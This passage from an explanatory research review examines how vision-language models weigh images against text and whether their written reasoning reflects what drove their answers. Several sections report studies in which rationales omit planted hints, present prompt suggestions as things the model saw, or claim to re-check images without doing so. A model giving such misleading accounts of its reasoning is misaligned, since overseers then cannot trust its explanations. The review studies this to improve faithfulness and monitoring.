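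The two studies used different images, so the rise from 17.1% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress. Some improvement is likely, though, because GPT-5 scored 30.7% on the older test, including 84.7% on the chess pieces. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) reports scores of about 92% on general counting for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Nobody seems to have published results for these models on altered images, and CounterCount shows that a model can score high on ordinary images but much lower on altered ones.

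### Failing to see and overriding what is seen

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may have failed to perceive the extra leg and guessed the usual number. Or it may have perceived the leg, but its text prior overrode what it perceived. Perfect vision would fix the first problem but not the second.

Alzahrani and colleagues point out that 77% of the errors on altered images were the usual count. They argue that a model that couldn't count would err both above and below the true count. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that recognises a dog but can't make out its legs would also answer "four".

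To separate the explanations, researchers can first ask the perceptual question alone, with nothing to suggest another answer, and keep only the images on which the model answers correctly. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) did this with pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. It kept only cases where the model named the altered colour when asked about the picture and the normal colour when asked what colour the object usually is. If the model then gives a wrong answer about one of these pictures, it is unlikely to be because it misperceived the colour. Fang and colleagues' follow-up questions about the women playing soccer served the same purpose, although the models' tendency to answer "yes" made them a weaker control.

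Counting is harder to control for, because "How many legs?" is already the perceptual question and the animal in the picture suggests the answer. Vo and colleagues therefore relied on indirect checks, as did Alzahrani and colleagues.

Both groups tested people. Vo and colleagues' participants counted the legs of altered animals correctly 93.8% of the time when they had two seconds to look. When they had a fifth of a second, they got 50% right and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so people also rely on expectation when they only get a glimpse. Humans can see the alterations, but a model's vision could still be too weak to detect them.

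When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds of their images, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the subject evidently causes some of the errors. But even after these changes, the models got most of Vo and colleagues' questions wrong, which suggests that they also had trouble seeing or counting.

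Vo and colleagues also showed the models the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.8% of the time. Vo and colleagues take this as a sign of how strong the bias is, but a model that can't detect the extra leg would also answer "yes".

One of their other experiments points more clearly to a failure to see. They gave o4-mini labelled examples and a hint that the animal in the test picture had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. If the prior had been the only obstacle, o4-mini should have started counting correctly once it stopped giving the usual number. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% with the same help, but this doesn't show that it counted the legs, because three quarters of the test animals had five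 legs, as did the unusual animal in the examples. Answering "five" every time would have scored 75%.

The main evidence for overriding comes from a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder, and the classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model's accuracy was 49.7%, no better than chance, so it didn't use information that the encoder's output contained. But the full model was also only 65.5% accurate at distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, a task with no memorised answer. It was bad at using counts in general, so the prior doesn't explain the whole failure. The classifier may also have learned to detect traces of image editing instead of legs.

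Both explanations probably apply to the counting failures, in proportions that these studies can't determine.

### Text that contradicts the picture

A tester can also leave the image unchanged and add a false description of it. This makes the perceptual control easy, because the tester can first ask the same question with the image alone. However, it tests whether a model follows supplied text, while altering the image tests whether the model relies on knowledge it memorised in training.

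Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on photographs, documents, maths problems and website screenshots. For the first three, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions for each question, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The researchers also tried unrelated Wikipedia passages. In the prompt, they warned the models that the text might contain errors.

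To measure how often a model followed the text, they looked only at questions where its answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone. They then gave it both and computed the text preference ratio:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}$$

Here p<sub>text</sub> is the share of combined answers that matched the text-only answer, and p<sub>image</sub> is the share that matched the image-only answer. The results below are for photographs with misleading text.

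| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy with misleading text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

The accuracy figures are good evidence of overriding. LLaVA-NeXT-7B must have answered at least 51% of the questions correctly with the image alone and then wrongly once the false text was added. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but surely not most. The ratio can understate the damage because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, lost 35 points of accuracy despite its fairly low ratio.

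Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", a phrase that fits some of the models better than others. Unrelated passages barely affected LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy, and correct descriptions raised it to 92.3%, so the model was sensitive to whether the text was relevant. It was much worse at distinguishing true relevant text from false. Claude Haiku followed correct descriptions 87% of the time and false ones 83%. Claude Sonnet mostly relied on the image for photographs and documents, but its text preference ratio rose to 29.1% on maths problems. All of these models are now old, and the results are weak evidence about current ones.

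Telling the models what to focus on made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when the model was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the image.

The website test shows how this could cause harm. The models had to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the site's HTML code, and a phishing site can put a false brand name in its code. When the code contained false names, Molmo-7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89%.

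Even text that makes no false claim can change a prediction. *Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on classifying patients for affective disorders and cognitive decline. The patients' brain scans carried no reliable diagnostic signal for individuals. Yet bringing the scans into the prompt raised some smaller models' F1 scores by up to 0.58, which the content of the scans can't explain.

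Models can also favor the image over the text. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes robot-control models that repeat an action they learned for a familiar scene when the instruction asks for a different action.

### Moving the evidence to a different answer

A model can respond to visual evidence and still apply it to the wrong answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a picture in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the woman's umbrella should make the answer "red" more likely if the question is about her umbrella, but not if it is about the boy's.

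The benchmark built on this idea has 28,000 multiple-choice problems, with 960 set aside for interventions. For these, the researchers record the probability a model gives each option before and after adding visual evidence. They make two kinds of change. Invalidation breaks the link between the evidence and the question, for instance by supplying a reading of the wrong object. Rebinding changes the question and the evidence together so that a different option becomes correct, which is possible for 707 of the problems.

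Four measures summarise the results. Clean gain is how much valid evidence raises the log-probability of the correct option. Invalid activity is the largest shift in probability that any invalid evidence causes. The other two, transfer (T) and leakage (L), describe what happens after rebinding:

$$T=\operatorname{mean}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{[\Delta_{\text{new}}]_+}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}\right),\qquad L=\operatorname{mean}\,\frac{[\Delta_{\text{old}}]_+}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

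Δ<sub>clean</sub> is the rise in the original option's probability with valid evidence. Δ<sub>new</sub> and Δ<sub>old</sub> are the changes in the probabilities of the new and original options after rebinding, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose valid evidence raises "blue" by 30 percentage points. If rebinding then raises "red" by 15 points and lowers "blue", transfer is 0.5 and leakage is 0. If "blue" stays 30 points up and "red" does not rise, transfer is 0 and leakage is 1.

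Four published models that reason with crops or image regions answered 71% to 75% of the 960 problems correctly, compared with 64.9% for the plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But their transfer was only 0.41 to 0.50, and their leakage was 0.25 to 0.31. In the worst invalid condition, irrelevant evidence moved 14% to 19% of the probability on average.

The researchers then gave the same visual readings to several add-on modules that combine evidence with a model's initial answer. The most accurate module got 84.6% right but had a transfer of 0.07 and a leakage of 0.66, so most of the evidence's effect stayed with the old answer. Their own module, RIVET, got 83.3% right with a transfer of 0.65 and a leakage of 0.21. A module can therefore be accurate even when what the evidence shows has very little bearing on which answer it helps.

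They also replaced the predicted readings with correct ones to test whether perception errors were limiting transfer. Transfer rose only from 0.07 to 0.10 for the most accurate module and from 0.65 to 0.69 for RIVET, so most of the problem lay in how the modules used the readings. This test separates perception from use more cleanly than the counting studies do, but it covers only add-on modules and doesn't show how an ordinary model uses visual information. The measures also require a fixed list of options, so they don't cover free-form answers.

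The rebinding test compares the answer to the new question with the starting probabilities for the old one, so part of the transfer could come from the change of question. The researchers also ran a test that kept the question fixed and varied only the evidence. With RIVET, relevant evidence raised the log-probability of the correct option by 0.229, and evidence about the wrong object or role raised it by 0.022. With a similar module that pools the evidence before considering each option, the increases were 0.225 and 0.063. RIVET's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come only from the change of question.

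### A model that keeps to the scan

Some models do follow the image when the text is misleading. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from the University of Michigan's health system. They tested whether false assumptions in a prompt changed how the model read a scan, and compared Neuro-VL with GPT-5.4, a general model from March 2026.

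| Scans | Prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 normal studies | Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| | Assumes disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| | Assumes disease in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| 246 studies with a tumour or stroke | Gives the correct diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| | Gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

On the normal scans, a response succeeded if it didn't assert any significant disease. The neutral prompt, which didn't suggest any disease, was the control for perception. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.7% of the scans with that prompt, so most of its failures when the prompt suggested disease came from the prompt and not from an inability to read a normal scan. In some of those failures, it described the suggested disease in detail.

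The tumour and stroke results are harder to interpret because the comparison has no neutral prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% when the question already contained the correct diagnosis, so it could have scored that well without reading the scan. The drop to 44.5% shows that it depended heavily on the prompt, but doesn't show whether it could have found the right diagnosis by itself.

Neuro-VL was right about 90.2% of the diseased scans despite a wrong diagnosis in the prompt, so its results can't come from a habit of calling everything normal. It also did well when the diagnosis was correct, so it doesn't simply contradict the user. Early versions tended to agree with false assumptions. Zhao and colleagues then added training examples that paired a question about one patient's scan with another patient's images and a reply correcting the mistake. It therefore seems possible to train a model to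 resist misleading text, at least in a narrow field. But the test prompts were similar in kind to those training examples, and Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested the model prospectively with clinicians.

### How much artificial images exaggerate

Falling back on the usual answer is often sensible. Suppose one dog photo in 100,000 shows five legs, and a model miscounts four legs as five in 1% of ordinary photos. Among 100,000 photos, it would count five legs about 1,000 times by mistake and once correctly, so it should answer "four" nearly every time it counts five. In a benchmark of altered photos, a count of five is usually correct, so the same habit lowers the model's score even though it is almost always right on ordinary photos.

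This defence has limits. If models were using the odds sensibly, their answers should change when they are told that the odds are different. But when Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were digitally altered and to count only what was visible, accuracy on the altered images rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Relying on the usual odds is also a bigger problem where exceptions are common or have serious consequences. Neuro-VL's test is more relevant to practice than most of the counting tests because referrals with the wrong suspected diagnosis, unlike five-legged dogs, are not very rare.

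The way researchers make the images can also distort the results. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 54.5% of 936 candidate images passed its checks, and only 36.4% of those meant for counting. Image generators seem to have similar biases to the models under test. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. The test images are therefore limited to what a generator can draw, and may not be typical of the exceptions a model would meet in use. Edited images may also differ from ordinary photos in ways that affect accuracy. To reduce this problem, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* ran the ordinary images through the same generator as the altered ones.

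These experiments mostly score answers, not the reasons given for them. Neuro-VL writes out its visual reasoning before each answer, and its answers held up well against misleading prompts, but Zhao and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answers.

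## Tests of whether the written reasoning reports what drove the answer

To check a rationale, researchers need independent evidence of what influenced the answer. They can plant an influence and see whether the rationale mentions it, or edit the rationale and see whether the answer changes. They can also give models a task that requires comparing pictures, then score each statement the models make.

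One example can illustrate all three designs. A photo shows a green banana on a kitchen counter, and the question is whether the banana is (A) yellow or (B) green. Without any intervention, the model writes that the peel is green from end to end and picks (B).

### Planting a hint

In the first design, the tester adds "I think the answer is (A)" to the question. If the model switches to (A), the hint caused the change, because nothing else is different. The rationale is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint and, for example, mentions only that the peel is bright yellow.

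Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran this test in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photo is closer to the camera. They planted three biases in the text and three similar ones in the image.

| In the text | In the image |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | A hint written on the image |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
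| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Each question had one version in which the bias favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The researchers kept a bias for a given model only if accuracy differed significantly between the versions. They then took the questions that the model got right with the helpful bias and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 sorted the rationales for these questions into three groups: those that openly relied on the bias, those that mentioned it but discarded it, and those that did not mention it. Only the first group counted as faithful.

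Whether a model admitted a bias depended mostly on how it had learned to reason. Ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-VL and models that had learned to reason by imitating written examples effectively never did, however strongly the bias affected them. QVQ, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which learned through reinforcement learning, admitted biases much more often. Even these models admitted image biases less often than text biases, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned more biases.

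Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested biases that models had learned on their own. In one dataset, models classify birds as waterbirds or land birds, and the background can mislead them. Depending on the model, 41% to 94% of rationales mentioned using the background. In another, models judge whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the dataset. At most 1% of rationales mentioned using gender. The researchers suggest that models mention an influence when it seems like a reasonable clue, as a lake is for a waterbird.

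That may be right, but there was also much less bias to report in the second dataset. Models were 7 to 64 percentage points more accurate on birds in their usual surroundings than on birds elsewhere. The equivalent gap for hair colour was never more than 10 points, and one model did slightly better on the people who didn't fit the pattern. These datasets have no paired versions of each question, so it is impossible to tell which individual answers changed because of gender.

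Some rationales argued for one answer and then gave the other. One said that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call these rationales inconsistent and found more of them when the bias favoured the wrong answer. The contradiction could be a useful warning because a reader can spot it without knowing about the bias. But inconsistent rationales were less common with image biases, which models also mention least often.

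### Admitting a hint and following it anyway

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that mentions a misleading hint is better at resisting it, using four open-weight models. In their main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes that it had got right without hints. The researchers marked a wrong answer first in the image alone, then in both the image and the text.

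| Misleading hint | Followed the hint | Followed it and mentioned no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Image and text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the second hint, the model acknowledged being influenced much more often and was misled slightly more often. Three of the four models showed this pattern on the polygons. Asking for disclosure had a similar effect. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its evidence and acknowledge any hints, its silent errors on 40 scenes fell from 6 to 0, but it still followed the hints on 39 of the scenes.

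A single admission score can also hide what a model left out. Of the 49 rationales that followed both hints, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the image marks, five both and six neither. The marks probably contributed to some of the 35 answers explained by the text alone, since they had misled the model on 44 of the 50 scenes when used without the text. But those 35 rationales aren't necessarily unfaithful, because the text may have been enough to change the answer and the model may not have detected the marks.

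Following a hint can be reasonable. Without hints, the model got only half of the original 100 polygon scenes right, so some of its 50 correct answers were probably guesses. A model that is guessing has good reason to take a suggestion. Doing so was less sensible when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, but the model still followed it on 43 of 49 scenes.

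### What an omission proves

Suppose the hint led the model to write "the peel is bright yellow", and that sentence then led it to pick (A). The rationale leaves out the hint, but the stated reason still affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count rationales as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. They used text-only, multi-step questions. For some models, more than half of the rationales that the hint test had flagged passed other tests of faithfulness. Unmentioned hints could change the answer through the written reasoning, as in the banana example. Models also mentioned hints far more often when allowed to generate more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

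*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposing position that rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues still want people to use rationales for communication and monitoring but verify them separately, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all rationales are faithful.

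Zaman and Srivastava correctly note that an omission doesn't prove the stated reasons had no effect. But someone relying on the banana answer could still be misled, because the sentence about the yellow peel is false and presents a suggestion from the prompt as something the model saw. An overseer needs to know about the hint even if it influenced the answer through the written reasoning. The problem may be worse in models trained to reason. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 analysis of 18 models, found that these models mention misleading text more often, but their long, fluent rationales can look grounded in the image while following that text.

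### Putting a false sentence in the reasoning

In the second design, the tester writes the first sentence of the model's reasoning, "The banana is yellow," and lets the model continue with the photo of the green banana still available. If the model answers "yellow", it has followed the text instead of the photo.

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tried this on ten open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used 3,000 questions, split evenly among everyday photos, charts and maths problems presented as images. As controls, they added a true sentence or a neutral one about examining the image carefully. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without an added sentence and with the true one, so the model could evidently read the image. The averages across the ten models were as follows.

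| Result | Photos | Charts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Correct after the false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the answer the false sentence implied | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Models differed widely in how often they recovered from the false sentence. On photos, Gemma-4-26B did so 84.0% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16.2%. Average recovery was 47.5% even on questions that a model had answered with more than 99% probability, so doubt about what the photo showed doesn't explain the failures.

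When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photo with a written description containing the same fact, the models' average rate of recovery from a false sentence in their own reasoning rose from 50% to 86%. Most of the models can therefore reject such a sentence, but they are much better at it when the contrary evidence is text. Starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image" made recovery even less common.

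Putting the sentence in the user's prompt instead had opposite effects on different models. Kimi-VL's recovery on photos rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma's fell from 84% to 37%. A model that resists misleading user prompts may therefore still follow errors in its own reasoning, and vice versa.

These results complicate the idea that reasoning should drive the answer. When a model adopts the false sentence, its written reasoning does influence its answer, as people usually want from a faithful rationale, but the model doesn't check that reasoning against the image. When a model silently recovers, its answer is right but the false sentence stays uncorrected in its reasoning. More than half of the recoveries in a labelled sample were silent. Among 2,914 traces whose reasoning explicitly settled on the false answer, 742 still ended with the correct one. Even Gemma openly corrected the false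 sentence, which is the best outcome, in under a third of its recoveries.

The researchers wrote the false sentence, though, and a model's own mistakes may affect its answer differently. If a model misperceives a green banana as yellow, the misperception can produce both the false sentence and the wrong answer, so deleting the sentence might not change the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided editing rationales partly for this reason. They also note that edited reasoning is unlike what the model normally produces. The neutral and true sentences show that inserting text isn't disruptive in itself, but they can't rule out this difference.

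Lyu and colleagues tried to make the models check inserted sentences by adding "Let me check this condition against the image." This improved recovery from false sentences on photos for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. On charts, however, it lowered Qwen3.6-35B's recovery by 14.5 points, and the model then got about a fifth of the questions wrong when the inserted sentence was true. Training InternVL3.5-8B on examples of recovering from false sentences worked better, raising its overall recovery from 61.1% to 88.4%. Training on the same questions with true sentences raised it only to 69.6%, so most of the gain came from the examples of recovery.

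### Swapping the picture instead

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, kept the reasoning the same and changed the image. In the banana example, the model would reason about the green banana, then the tester would swap in a photo of a yellow one and add "Wait, let me check the image again." A model that actually checked the image would change its answer.

One study built 800 pairs of similar images from maths and university-level benchmarks and tested 15 models on them. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got 88.8% right when it saw the second image from the start, but 34.1% when the second image replaced the first after the model had reasoned about the first. Models trained for long reasoning did worse than their ordinary versions. After the swap, accuracy fell by 48.3 points for Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and by 17.9 points for the Instruct version.

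The large model could still detect the change when the user asked it to check in a new message. Its accuracy returned to 85.4%, with the old reasoning still in its context. Shi and colleagues inserted the "Wait" sentence themselves, so the contrast depends on whether the request appears in the model's reasoning or in a user's message.

Images don't normally change while a model is reasoning, so the size of these drops doesn't indicate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. If the first reading was correct, checking again would just confirm it. But a reader who sees "let me check the image again" in a trace will probably assume that the model looked again, and this experiment shows that the phrase is poor evidence that it did.

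### Scoring a spot-the-difference task

In the third design, the tester gives the model two copies of the kitchen photo that differ only in the colour of the banana and asks what changed. The question doesn't mention the banana, so the text prior helps little, and the tester can check each claimed difference against the edit.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 such pairs made from everyday photos. Two thousand pairs have one difference, and the rest have two to five. Each edit recolours, removes or moves an object, and people verified the results. For pairs with several differences, the researchers asked a model how many there were, then repeated its number back to it and asked it to find the differences. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each claimed difference matched a real edit, and called the share that did the model's "difference reasoning faithfulness".

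GLM-4.5V had the highest score of the 12 models, 58.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.4% and GPT-4o 39.3%. On the pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues also asked whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o answered "yes" to both questions for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Some smaller models gave fewer contradictory answers on hard pairs, but only because they missed the difference and consistently answered that the pictures were the same.

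Lv and colleagues use the phrase "seeing but lying" for models that detect a change between two pictures and then misreport it. GLM-4.5V, for example, scores 92.5% on detection. A gap between detecting changes and reporting them correctly doesn't justify the phrase, because noticing that two pictures differ is easier than identifying what changed. A model could detect a change near a fruit bowl and make an honest mistake about which fruit it was. A model that counted too many differences is also under pressure to report some that don't exist when the follow-up question asks what they are.

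A more basic problem is that the score measures whether statements are true of the pictures, not whether they drove the answer. If a model misperceives the banana as brown and reports that it turned brown, its statement is false but may faithfully report what led to its answer. In the earlier ripe banana example, the description was true but had no bearing on the answer. SPD-Faith Bench is a useful test of visual accuracy, but a high score wouldn't show that a model's rationales are faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

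Lv and colleagues sort the errors into two failure modes using maps of attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. In perceptual blindness, the model gives almost no attention to the changed region and guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly, which they interpret as a rationalisation overriding what the model perceived. But a model could attend to a banana and still misperceive its colour, so an ordinary misperception could produce the same pattern.

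Their proposed repair, SAGE, adjusts the model while it is running and needs no training:

1. It increases attention to the image and reduces attention to the system prompt.
2. It dampens the layers' feed-forward parts, which may add stored knowledge, when their output diverges from that of the attention parts.
3. It compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a copy that hides the most relevant regions, and favours words that depend on those regions.

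SAGE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 29.5% to 33.7%. This was better than the five alternatives tested, but about two thirds of the model's claims were still wrong.

### Crops that don't affect the answer

Some models crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. In the banana example, the model would zoom in on the fruit before answering. The model may not have needed the crop to reach its answer, even though a crop looks like stronger evidence than a sentence because the reader can inspect it.

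*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether crops contained the right object. It tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models trained to zoom, on V*, a benchmark about small objects in high-resolution photos. In 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's, at least one crop contained an object the question asked about. The other correct answers can't have been visually based on the crops, though the models may have used the full photo, which remained available.

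In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the models' reasoning by either swapping the image crops for other parts of the photo or having GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. On V*, wrong crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.0 point and Pixel-Reasoner's by 1.6, but neither drop was statistically significant. Mistakes in the text lowered their accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

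This comparison probably underestimates how much the crops matter, because the researchers changed the crops but kept the text fixed. Suppose the model zoomed in and wrote "the banana is green". If the researchers then replace the crop with a patch of kitchen counter, the model can still answer from that sentence, even though the original crop may have mattered a great deal when the model wrote it.

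Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by replacing every crop with a random one while the model was still reasoning, so everything it wrote afterwards came from the wrong crops. They tested six models and got these results on V*.

| Model | No cropping | Its own crops | Random crops | Reached the crop limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
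| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes's crops don't seem to affect its answers. It was equally accurate with its own crops, random crops and no crops. Its reasoning can therefore show a correct crop of the right object that didn't affect the answer. The model may still have used the photo, since it could answer most of these questions from the full image. Results also vary by task. Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's score by only 2.1 points on V*, but by 15.1 on a benchmark of harder real-world scenes.

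The large drops for the last three models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points with random crops, but its own crops had improved its accuracy by only 6.9 points over not cropping. Most of the loss must therefore come from the harm done by bad crops rather than the absence of evidence from good ones. The models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept requesting another until they reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, they recovered part of the lost accuracy but still did much worse than with their own crops.

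To measure what an individual crop contributed, Wang and colleagues stopped the model just after the crop and read off the probabilities of the answer options. Let g be the probability of the correct option minus that of the likeliest wrong one. The visual evidence gain is the difference between g with the real crop and g with a random crop, after identical reasoning:

$$\text{VEG}=g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{random}}$$

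If "green" leads "yellow" by 0.9 after a crop of the banana and by 0.5 after a crop of the counter, the gain is 0.4. The average gain on V* was 0.05 for DeepEyes, 0.06 for Mini-o3 and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The gain was within 0.01 of zero for 81% of DeepEyes's crops and 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Qwen3-VL-8B was often almost certain of the answer before it zoomed in, so the crop could add little. When it was less certain, the average gain was 0.55, so it used some crops heavily and others not at all.

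Better crops don't guarantee that a model will depend on them. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained a model with an extra reward when another model could answer the question from the crops alone. On V*, its crops were enough to answer correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 points, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8. The true effect of the crops may be larger, because the text again stayed fixed when the crops changed.

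All of these cropping experiments used open models. Outsiders can't run the same tests on closed models such as OpenAI's o3, because they can't replace the crops or read the answer probabilities.

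## Measurements inside the model

The tests so far compare outputs from different runs, so they can't show whether a model used the image for one particular answer. Measurements inside the model could in principle show this, because they examine the run that produced the answer. Researchers have estimated how much each input contributed to an answer, trained classifiers on the model's internal activity, and followed visual information from layer to layer.

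### Dividing the credit between image and text

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to share a team's payoff fairly among its members. Imagine revealing the inputs to a model one at a time in random order and recording how much each one changes the probability of the answer. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

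$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{j\})-\mathrm{val}(S)\bigr]$$

N is the full set of p inputs, S is a set of inputs already revealed, and val(S) is the probability of the answer when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input j.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used these values to measure how much a model relies on each kind of input. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on accuracy, because a model can use the image and still answer wrongly. MM-SHAP adds up the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens (Φ<sub>T</sub>) and of the image patches (Φ<sub>I</sub>), then takes each as a share of the total:

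$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I},\qquad \text{V-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

Because the values are absolute, a patch that lowers the probability of the answer also counts as used.

Here is a made-up case with four inputs: the words "colour" and "banana", a patch showing the peel and a patch showing the kitchen counter. With everything hidden, the model gives "yellow" a probability of 10%. The word "colour" adds 20 percentage points. Either "banana" or the peel adds 60 points, but having both adds no more than having one. The counter adds nothing, so the probability with all four inputs is 90%.

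The peel adds 60 points if it appears before "banana" and nothing if it appears after. In the formula, the sets without "banana" are the empty set, with weight 1/4, and three others with weight 1/12 each. These weights add up to 1/2, so the peel's value is half of 60, or 30 points. By the same reasoning, "banana" gets 30, while "colour" gets 20 and the counter 0. The text share is therefore 50/80, or 62.5%, and the image share is 37.5%.

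If a tester hides both patches and keeps the question, the probability of "yellow" stays at 90%. An image-removal test would show no effect, although MM-SHAP gives the image more than a third of the credit. MM-SHAP averages over many partial inputs that the model would never receive in normal use, so an image share above zero doesn't mean the answer depended on the image.

### Comparing the answer with the explanation

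Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied MM-SHAP to four 7-billion-parameter models that generate text. They also used a related measure, CC-SHAP, to check whether the inputs behind an answer were the same as those behind its explanation. For each output token, they scaled the Shapley values so that their absolute values summed to 1. They then averaged the scaled values over all the tokens in the answer to get a list a, and over all the tokens in the explanation to get a list e. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

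$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the inputs contributed in the same proportions, 0 means the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. In the banana case, the answer's list is 0.25 for "colour", 0.375 for "banana", 0.375 for the peel and 0 for the counter. Suppose the explanation "The peel is bright yellow" has the list 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. CC-SHAP is then 0.76, and the text share falls from 62.5% for the answer to 20% for the explanation.

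These are the results for 100 questions from the VQA dataset, with the explanation written after the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Text share of answer | Text share of explanation | CC-SHAP |
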